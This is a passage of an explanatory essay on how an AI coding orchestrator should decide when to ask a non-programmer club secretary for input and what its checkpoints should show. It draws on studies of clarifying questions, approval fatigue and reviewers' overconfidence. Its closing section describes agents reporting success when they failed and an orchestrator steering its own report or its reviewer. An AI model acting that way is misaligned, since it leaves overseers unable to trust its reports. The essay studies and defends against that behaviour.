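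Some interruptions also take longer to recover from than others. Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which programmers took 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture and security work. A secretary who is waiting for the site anyway may lose much less time. But in a team, many workers need the same person's attention. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that an agent can first search for the missing information itself, which leaves the person free to help with other tasks, or it can continue with other work while it waits for an answer.

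No product seems to apply such a rule yet. Bui and Evangelopoulos reviewed public material on widely used coding agents and found none that documents a meaningful cost of interruption. For now, the rule is mainly useful to people who design orchestrators or write standing instructions for them.

### Questions that users can answer

Research on agents that ask about missing requirements suggests how an orchestrator could find questions with a high d. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from descriptions of real software problems, and an agent's success rate at fixing them fell from 43.8 to 23.7 percent. They also found that the questions a user could answer tended to be about things the user can observe, such as which URL appears in the error message, while those a user could not answer were often about the program's inner workings, such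 as the state of its cache manager.

The researchers trained a small model to ask questions that are both useful and answerable. The agent solved as many problems with this model's questions as with GPT-5's, although the small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per problem and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Asking more questions often didn't improve results and sometimes made them worse, because irrelevant answers interfered with the agent's work.

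These results probably overstate what the secretary could answer. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the complete problem description. The researchers counted a question as answerable if that description contained the answer, and such descriptions contain technical details a club secretary wouldn't know.

An orchestrator could ask most of its questions in one session before the workers start. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 100 tasks built from real jobs on the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. In the original conversations, many requirements came out only after the client's first message, and on average 69.2 percent of these appeared in the first quarter of the recorded conversation. The orchestrator would still need a way to ask later, since nearly a third came up after that.

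Coding agents sometimes built faulty software even when their questions were answered well. In the experiment, they questioned a simulated client and then built the software without further help. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5 percent on a separate test of whether it had understood the requirements, but only 67 percent of its programs passed all the acceptance tests. The simulated client knew every requirement, and another agent checked its replies before the coding agent saw them. A real secretary would forget things and contradict earlier answers, so the score might well be lower.

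Claude Code already stops for many reasons, and a non-expert can handle some of these stops better than others. In Anthropic's sample, 35 percent of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches and 13 percent were to clarify a vague request. The secretary can usually clarify a vague request, but can choose between approaches only when the difference affects the club and not just the code.

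### How experienced developers divide the decisions

Most experienced users of coding agents prefer occasional check-ins to constant questions or silence until the end. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 of these users, nearly all with at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from the agent only when something risky or unexpected happened. *Hedwig* also cites a study of 48 people by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues, in which 81 percent preferred checkpoints along the way.

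Hedwig is a coding agent that learns when to ask the user. The user can set hard limits, such as a folder the agent must never change, and the surrounding software enforces them regardless of the model's output. For other actions, a small statistical model gives each proposed action a score based on 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security, and how often the user has approved or refused similar ones. In the paper's example, Hedwig goes ahead silently if the score is above 0.9, goes ahead but lists the action in a summary if it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and stops to ask if it is below 0.2.

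The researchers tested Hedwig on two small tasks with 11 changes to files, using simulated developers and running each test only once. For a cautious developer, another model judged that four changes needed approval. Hedwig asked about all four and two others. Claude Code, which had written instructions to ask about such changes, asked about only two of the four. For a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none.

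Hedwig treats every approval as evidence that similar actions are safe, so a secretary who approves technical changes without understanding them would gradually teach it to stop asking about such changes. An orchestrator should therefore learn only from answers the user was qualified to give. Hedwig also does not yet account for whether a change can be undone, and it cannot hand work to other agents.

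Programmers do much of their oversight before the agent starts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, sometimes watched it run, and reviewed the result. They rarely watched closely, partly because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The secretary can also take part in the planning and ask for small tasks.

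The developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed the results. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and skimmed for anything odd. When they didn't know a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One described their attitude to an unfamiliar software library as "I never used it, so yes you are right!" A professional's approval outside their field can therefore be no more reliable than the secretary's, and an orchestrator shouldn't assume that every programmer can answer every technical question.

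### Few interruptions or mandatory ones

Approval fatigue is the main argument for interrupting people rarely. Anthropic argues that requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), mentions oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" as one way that teams of agents can fail. Companies that sell agents benefit when their products run longer without stopping, but the testers' approval of dangerous commands suggests that approval fatigue is real.

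The case for mandatory approval is that an agent free to decide when to ask may be overconfident and skip the questions it most needs to ask. The asking rule depends on p, which the agent has to estimate itself. Suppose an orchestrator estimates a 0.1 percent chance that its change to the member records is wrong. With a loss of $2,000 and a d of 0.9, it calculates that a question is worth $1.80, less than the $5 it costs, so it doesn't ask. If the true chance is 5 percent, the question was worth $90.

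Some decisions also belong to the club even when an agent would probably guess right. For example, the secretary or the committee has to decide who may read a child's medical notes, because they answer to the parents for that decision. An agent cannot gain that authority by calculating expected losses.

A short list of mandatory approvals can address both arguments. In about a million actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents, 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. At that rate, an orchestrator that stopped for every irreversible action would ask for approval about 8 times per 1,000 actions. Claude judged reversibility from limited information, and the share could be higher for agents working on a live site. But most of the work on the club's site should happen in staging, where hardly anything is irreversible.

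Each mandatory request should still include something the secretary can judge. Before a release, the secretary can register a family in staging and check that the fee is right, while a separate checker confirms the access rules. The operator of the healthcare platform approved releases in much the same way. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. That is good advice for programmers, but it gives the secretary little protection against a technical mistake.

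A few actions should be blocked outright rather than left to approval. Claude Code's automatic mode never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave that mode or run the command personally. This is a sensible model for the last column of the club's table, because if the orchestrator has no way to request an action, a tired secretary can't approve it.

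### When to bring in a specialist

The secretary and a reviewer agent may both lack the skill to decide whether the site protects the medical notes. The asking rule also gives a rough idea of when to pay a programmer. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the site has a serious fault in its access rules, and a $600 review would find such a fault 80 percent of the time. The 30 percent figure is not exaggerated, since Deng and colleagues found broken access control in 64 percent of the live applications they audited.

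If such a fault would cost $2,000 on average, the review is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × $2,000, or $480, and the club should not pay for it. If the average loss is $20,000, the review is worth $4,800. The average should account for the chance that nobody ever discovers the fault, and include harm to members, who would suffer most from a leak. The club could instead reduce the loss by keeping medical notes on paper, which may be the cheapest protection.

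The best time for a review is after the site is built but before it holds real records. Later changes to logins, payments or access to personal data are good reasons for another review. So is a disagreement between two reviewer agents about a serious fault, because the secretary can't tell which one is right.

Hiring a specialist partly brings back the original problem, because the secretary can't judge the specialist's work either. Economists call a service a credence good if buyers can't judge its quality even after receiving it. Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term in 1973. Car repair is a common example. The mechanic who says a gearbox needs replacing also gets paid to replace it, and the owner drives away in a working car without ever learning whether a small adjustment would have been enough. A seller in this position can do too much work, do too little, or charge for work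 that never happened.

A security review has the same problem. If nobody breaks into the site during its first year, the secretary can't tell whether the reviewer was thorough or the club was lucky. An orchestrator is like the mechanic because it decides what the site needs, has the work done and reports that all is well.

One remedy is to separate diagnosis from repair. The club pays a specialist a fixed fee to look for faults, and the specialist agrees in advance not to fix them, so they gain nothing by inventing or exaggerating problems. Separating the two jobs usually means paying a second expert to learn the system and make the repairs. Coding agents lower that cost, because current ones can usually repair a fault once someone has described it well. The specialist can then test the repairs for a fee agreed at the start.

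With a fixed fee, the specialist earns the same for a quick look as for a careful one. The secretary can ask for a list of what the specialist examined and a demonstration of each fault in staging. The secretary can also have an agent plant a fault or two beforehand, as with tests and reviewer agents, and see whether the report mentions them. This doesn't require reading any code, and a missed fault is a reason to doubt the review.

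## What a checkpoint should show someone who cannot read code

Once an orchestrator decides to stop and ask, it must choose what to show the secretary. The checkpoint protects the club only if the secretary can tell from the screen when something is wrong.

### Two ways to ask about the same release

Suppose the payments worker has finished and the orchestrator wants to publish the site. It could send this:

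> The payments module is complete. I refactored refund handling, all 47 tests pass, and code review found no blocking issues. Publish to the live site? Yes / No

The secretary has no reason to answer no. Yet all 47 tests could pass on code with the fault that Dissanayake and colleagues planted in their billing task, which ignored refunds when it added up what a member owed. A better checkpoint for the same code might read:

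A checkpoint for a club's website could ask, "Does a member who got a refund still owe the fee?" It would explain that the site's private copy charged an invented member £40 and refunded it, but the member's page still shows £40 owing. If the site is published now, anyone who gets a refund will see a bill and get an email reminder on the first of the month. The old version can be restored in a few minutes, but emails can't be taken back. The checkpoint would report that a test family joined and paid, and that the card company's test record shows one payment. It would also report that the site refused to show a child's medical notes to a test login for an ordinary member, both on the page and directly from the storage. It would say that the declined card test crashed and that nobody has tried to restore a backup. It would include the agents' disagreement, since the payments worker left the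 fee owing on purpose and the reviewer agent reported it as a fault. The person could answer that the member owes nothing and ask to see the fix, or that the fee is still due and the missing checks should be finished before they are asked about publishing. They could also say that it depends on why the club gave the refund, and explain, or that they don't know and want payments kept off while they ask the treasurer.

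The secretary knows the club well enough to answer this, and the answer isn't always no. A member who left before the season should owe nothing, but one who wanted the money back so she could pay by bank transfer still owes £40. With the first message, the secretary would have approved one of these rules without knowing there was a choice.

Somebody has to try a refund before the second message can be written. In the club's project, the payments worker had noted that it was unclear how a refund should affect a membership. An orchestrator that collects such doubts and tests each one will have cases to show. If it collects only results, it will have little to send except the first message.

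### What to include

The parts of the better message correspond to ways in which oversight has failed elsewhere.

| Include | Problem it addresses | Example for the club |
|---|---|---|
| The decision, described by its consequences | People approve technical requests they can't judge | "Should the treasurer be able to read medical notes?" |
| One concrete case and its result | People check, but never try the case that would expose the fault | A £40 charge, a £40 refund and the balance afterwards |
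| What each check observed, and whether it ran | A check that crashed can look like one that passed | "Restored last night's backup and found all 212 members" |
| What nobody has checked | Summaries leave out unfinished tests | "The declined-card test did not finish" |
| Any disagreement between agents | Agents notice a contradiction and carry on | "The reviewer agent calls this a fault" |
| Whether the club can undo the step | A quick approval can do permanent harm | "You can restore the page but not recall the emails" |
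| Real alternatives, including stopping | People approve almost every request they see | "Publish the member list and leave payments off" |

Dissanayake and colleagues propose something similar to the middle rows. They suggest that future systems show what passing checks establish and which requirements nobody has tested, but they did not try this out. Other researchers have tested some of the remaining items one at a time, mostly on programmers.

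The right evidence also depends on the job and the person. In *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent should, for example, show a web page as a picture and briefly summarise a data-processing job, including how it handled missing values. They define verifiability as how often a person's judgement of the work agrees with the correct judgement. This is a sensible score for a checkpoint because it doesn't depend on whether people like the format.

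Average accuracy can hide missed faults. If two of twenty releases are faulty, a secretary who approves all twenty is right 90 percent of the time but catches neither fault. Comparisons of checkpoint formats should therefore report separately how many faulty releases reviewers catch.

Wang, Yang and colleagues report no experiment with users in their position paper, and they leave open how much information people can take in before their judgement suffers. This matters because the better message is several times as long as the poor one. If the question and the case are at the top, a hurried secretary at least reads the most useful part.

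### Confirming a rule with an example

An example can settle what a request means before anyone relies on the code. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) considers a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One program might keep a single copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. Another might drop every number that appears twice and return 1, 3, 4. If a club secretary asked to remove duplicate members, the second program would delete everyone who had accidentally registered twice. Showing the secretary one such member's two entries and asking what should remain would prevent that.

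TiCoder, a research system from Microsoft, looks for such examples automatically:

1. A model writes several programs for the same request, along with several tests. Each test has an input and an expected result.
2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It picks the test that divides the programs most evenly into those that pass and those that fail, and asks the user whether the expected result is right.
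4. The user answers yes, no, or that the case makes no sense. After a yes or no, TiCoder discards the programs that contradict the answer.
5. It repeats the last two steps until it reaches a set number of questions or has no useful tests left.

TiCoder ranks each test by how evenly it splits the versions of the code, dividing the size of the smaller group by the size of the larger. Suppose an agent has written five versions of the club's fee rule. If a member joins in June, three versions charge them again in September and two don't, so that test scores 2/3. All five versions treat a member who joins in September the same way, so that test scores 0 and TiCoder wouldn't show it to the user.

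The method can miss a mistake that all the programs share. If all five versions start the year on the day of payment, the June case also scores 0, and the secretary never hears about it. Someone still has to ask directly when the club's year begins.

In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) tried TiCoder with 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities, who had to pick the correct program from a set of suggestions. They succeeded 40 percent of the time with an ordinary list of five, and 84 percent when they first judged examples as right or wrong. They also reported much less mental effort when they judged examples first. Part of the improvement probably came from having fewer programs to read, since their judgments had already removed one or two wrong ones.

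In a third version, participants had to supply the expected result themselves before choosing a program, and they succeeded 64 percent of the time, not significantly more often than with the ordinary list. One example asked for the smallest number missing from 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, agreed with it. When TiCoder hid the answer, half the participants said 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have agreed with a wrong answer if TiCoder had proposed one.

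They consider a way to skip questions essential, because a wrong answer eliminates every correct program. This is a good reason for the club's checkpoint to offer "I don't know" as a choice.

The number of questions can be small. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, reports that the system asked an average of 1.7 questions on one set of short programming problems and 1.5 on another before it found an example that matched the intended behaviour. A website has far more rules than one short function, so the orchestrator would have to ask only about the rules that matter to the club.

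All the participants in the 2024 study could program, and the examples were written in Python. A treasurer might judge a charge and a refund more easily than those programmers judged a list of numbers, but the study doesn't show this.

### Describing the program in plain language

An orchestrator can also translate code into ordinary sentences. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues built this into a spreadsheet for people with little or no programming skill in *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023). The user typed a request such as "Create a new column with the year", and a model wrote code that the user never saw. The system ran the code and translated it into plain-language steps that the user could edit and run again.

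In a study with 24 people, those who saw such steps recovered better from the system's failures than those who used a version based on general guidelines for phrasing requests. They also felt more confident and more in control, but that doesn't mean they caught more errors.

*Co-audit* (2023) argues that step-by-step restatement helps non-experts spot faulty logic. *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025) mentions a later tool, SQLucid, that gives editable explanations of database queries. But *SimStep* (2025), which describes a tool for teachers who build simulations, warns that plain language hides a program's structure and makes errors hard to isolate.

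For the club, it matters whether the sentences come from the code or the brief. A description based on the brief might read "Members can see their own details". If the code never checks who owns a record, an accurate description of the code would read "Anyone who is logged in can open any record by its number", and the secretary would object to that at once.

The most direct evidence on non-programmers is discouraging. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of eight data analyses that an AI had done in code. None had worked in programming or data science. The researchers edited the accounts by hand where they didn't match the code, warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered bonuses for finding them.

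Even so, participants found none of the flaws consistently, and all ten participants missed some serious ones. Many of these flaws took no technical knowledge to recognise. For example, most participants didn't notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays. They were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one, which is a reason to list what nobody has checked rather than rely on the secretary to notice it.

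Virk and Liu then tried two other formats with 18 more people. In one task, the AI was supposed to examine prices from $800 to $1,200 but tried only $1,000. Five of the ten participants who read ordinary paragraphs had noticed this. Eight of nine noticed it when the account was divided into clear steps, but only four of nine did when each step also came with two alternative methods. But on four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were small, and the alternatives were often too technical for participants to judge. The club's secretary would do better with choices such as "leave payments off for now" than with a choice between two database designs.

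Several participants wanted concrete results. One chief marketing officer complained, "we're just supposed to trust the results." Business knowledge may have helped so little because the participants were judging descriptions of a method. With the £40 case, the secretary can see what the software did to one member.

### Explanations that raise confidence

Even programmers have trouble judging AI-written rules, and explanations may not help. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result, such as "after a full refund, the balance is zero".

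The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, about what they would have got by guessing. Their confidence averaged roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases. Experience made no measurable difference.

These rates show that approval can be weak evidence of correctness. Half of the assertions in the experiment were incorrect, and about 40 percent of those the programmers accepted were wrong. If 10 percent of the assertions had been incorrect and the programmers had judged them equally well, about 7 percent of those they accepted would have been wrong.

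Plain-language comments did not help overall, even when they were accurate. Comments that left out a condition were the most worrying. Programmers who saw them judged 54 percent of assertions correctly, compared with 63 percent when there was no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but the programmers were significantly more confident, at 4.25 compared with 3.99. "Refunds are handled correctly" is such a comment, because it doesn't say what "correctly" means.

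In a follow-up, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where these participants decided an assertion was wrong, they used an example that broke it, mostly to confirm a suspicion. The secretary may never suspect anything, so the checkpoint has to supply the example.

### Making people think before they approve

A checkpoint can also require people to think before they answer, which researchers call a cognitive forcing function. Jarmak's examples include having reviewers write down their own answer before they see the agent's, or name the failure they expect before they see a test result. The orchestrator could ask the secretary what a refunded member should owe before showing the £40. The TiCoder study found that people make mistakes when they supply answers, but here a mistake would lead to a conversation rather than to correct programs being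 discarded.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested cognitive forcing functions with 199 people in 2021. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the functions reduced overreliance on AI, but that people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

Ghosh and colleagues compared two kinds of question about an AI's plan. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for writing tasks, and three of the five plans contained a planted error. One group had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed. A second had to choose the most critical step and work out what would happen if it changed or failed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth answered neither.

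The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and added no mental load. Asking both questions did not help further and may have done harm. Participants found the question about failure more helpful, so their preferences did not predict which format worked best.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. Their involvement in planning helped repair flawed plans but sometimes damaged good ones. It also took more mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions. Plausible plans still misled participants into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

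Neither of the last two experiments involved building software, but they suggest that the orchestrator should ask the secretary about the plan's assumptions rather than invite her to rewrite it. Jarmak also warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past a compulsory question. For the club, one such question before a release is probably enough.

### Checkpoints from the first requirements to the live site

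The club's project needs about six planned checkpoints. The rule for when to ask can add others if something unexpected comes up.

| Stage | What the orchestrator gathers from its workers | What the secretary can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing the requirements | Anything each worker would have to guess | The club's rules, settled with examples |
| Approving the plan | The briefs, and the assumptions behind them | Whether an assumption is false or a rule is missing |
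| First working version | A private copy, awkward test cases and a list of unfinished parts | Whether ordinary club tasks come out right |
| Change of scope | New costs, new uses of personal data, and tests that would have to change | Whether the club wants the change on those terms |
| Release | Results from separate checkers, missing checks, disagreements and a restored backup | Publish, publish part of the site, get help, or wait |
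| After release | Payments, failed jobs and complaints, compared with the club's own records | Correct a record, switch off a feature, or contact members |

Before building starts, the orchestrator can send each worker a draft brief and ask what is unclear. It should answer what it can from the project's files and take the remaining questions to the secretary. The answers are useful long afterwards. Lahiri notes that the examples people approved in TiCoder remained as tests for later changes, and the case of the member who joins in June could serve as such a test for the club.

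At the planning stage, the secretary is more likely to catch a false assumption if the orchestrator states it separately. "The member records use one email address per person. Do any of your members share one?" is easier to answer than "Do you approve this plan?" The secretary should also be able to open the full briefs, because a list of assumptions won't reveal a missing rule, such as the one about coaches.

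The first working version should include invented members with awkward details, such as two sisters who share an email address and a junior who turns eighteen in March. The secretary can then follow a family from registration to payment to the coach's list. If part of the site isn't ready, the orchestrator should mark it on the page itself. Otherwise the secretary may log in successfully and approve the login without knowing that it accepts any password.

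Changes of scope often sound small. Suppose the coaches ask for text messages when training is cancelled. The messaging worker would have to report that the site will send parents' phone numbers to another company, that each message costs money, and that the club can't get the numbers back. The secretary can compare this with continuing to use email. The same checkpoint should apply when a worker proposes adding an outside service on its own initiative.

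At release, the refund question should come before any request to publish, as in the better message. If the checkers still disagree about who can read the medical notes, the secretary's useful choices are to launch without the notes or pay a specialist.

After release, the orchestrator can compare records that should match. Suppose the card company lists 118 payments and the site shows 121 paid-up members. Three people may have got in without paying, or they may have given the treasurer cash. An agent can find this difference, but only someone at the club can explain it. The secretary should put the comparison in her own calendar, because the orchestrator may not start again by itself and she could easily overlook a missing report.

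### When the orchestrator writes its own report

The main objection to all this is that the orchestrator writes the report the secretary uses to judge it. It chooses the case, describes the checks and decides which disagreements to mention. It could fill in every part of a good checkpoint and still be wrong. A detailed false report might do more harm than "all tests pass", because it gives the secretary more reasons to believe it.

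Agents sometimes report success when they have failed. An orchestrator can do this without intending to deceive anyone. If it wrongly concludes that a worker tested declined cards, it will list that test as finished.

One partial remedy is to take the evidence directly from the tools. The software around the agents can record when a test started, what result it returned and whether it crashed, then copy this into the checkpoint without letting the orchestrator edit it. It can also compare the results with a list of checks fixed during planning. If the plan called for twelve checks and the records contain ten results, the other two appear as "not run", whatever the orchestrator wrote.

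*From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a display built from an agent's recorded actions. It draws each run as a path from the user's request to the outcome, which users can open step by step. Summaries help them spot runs that were unusually expensive or abnormal. The secretary might not understand most of the steps, but she could see that a test had stopped halfway.

Where possible, the evidence should come from a system that the agents can't change. The secretary can look for the payment on the card company's own page instead of relying on a report that it arrived.

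Recorded evidence can still mislead, because a test can contain the same mistake as the code. Wang, Yang and colleagues point out that when an AI writes both, the user also has to check whether the tests capture what they wanted. The records also can't show that a check is missing if nobody planned it.

The other partial remedy is to have a separate agent write the summary. It should receive the secretary's original messages, the recorded results and access to the private copy, but not the orchestrator's summary, because model judges tend to treat confident language as evidence of success. The separate agent should also choose the case that the secretary sees, because the orchestrator might pick one already known to work. The separate agent's instructions should come from the product or a fixed file, because an orchestrator that wrote them could still steer the result.

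A separate agent may have the same blind spots, and its summary is another report to judge. According to Ferris and Bonilla, the operator of the healthcare platform had to know what each reviewer had observed, what conclusions its findings could support, and what action could follow from them. So a second summary is most useful when it replaces the orchestrator's, because otherwise the secretary has to work out which one to believe.

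The secretary can test these arrangements before relying on them. She could have a new agent break the refund rule in the private copy without telling the orchestrator, then wait for the next checkpoint. If that checkpoint shows refunds working, the club will know not to trust that part of it, and no member will have received a wrong bill.
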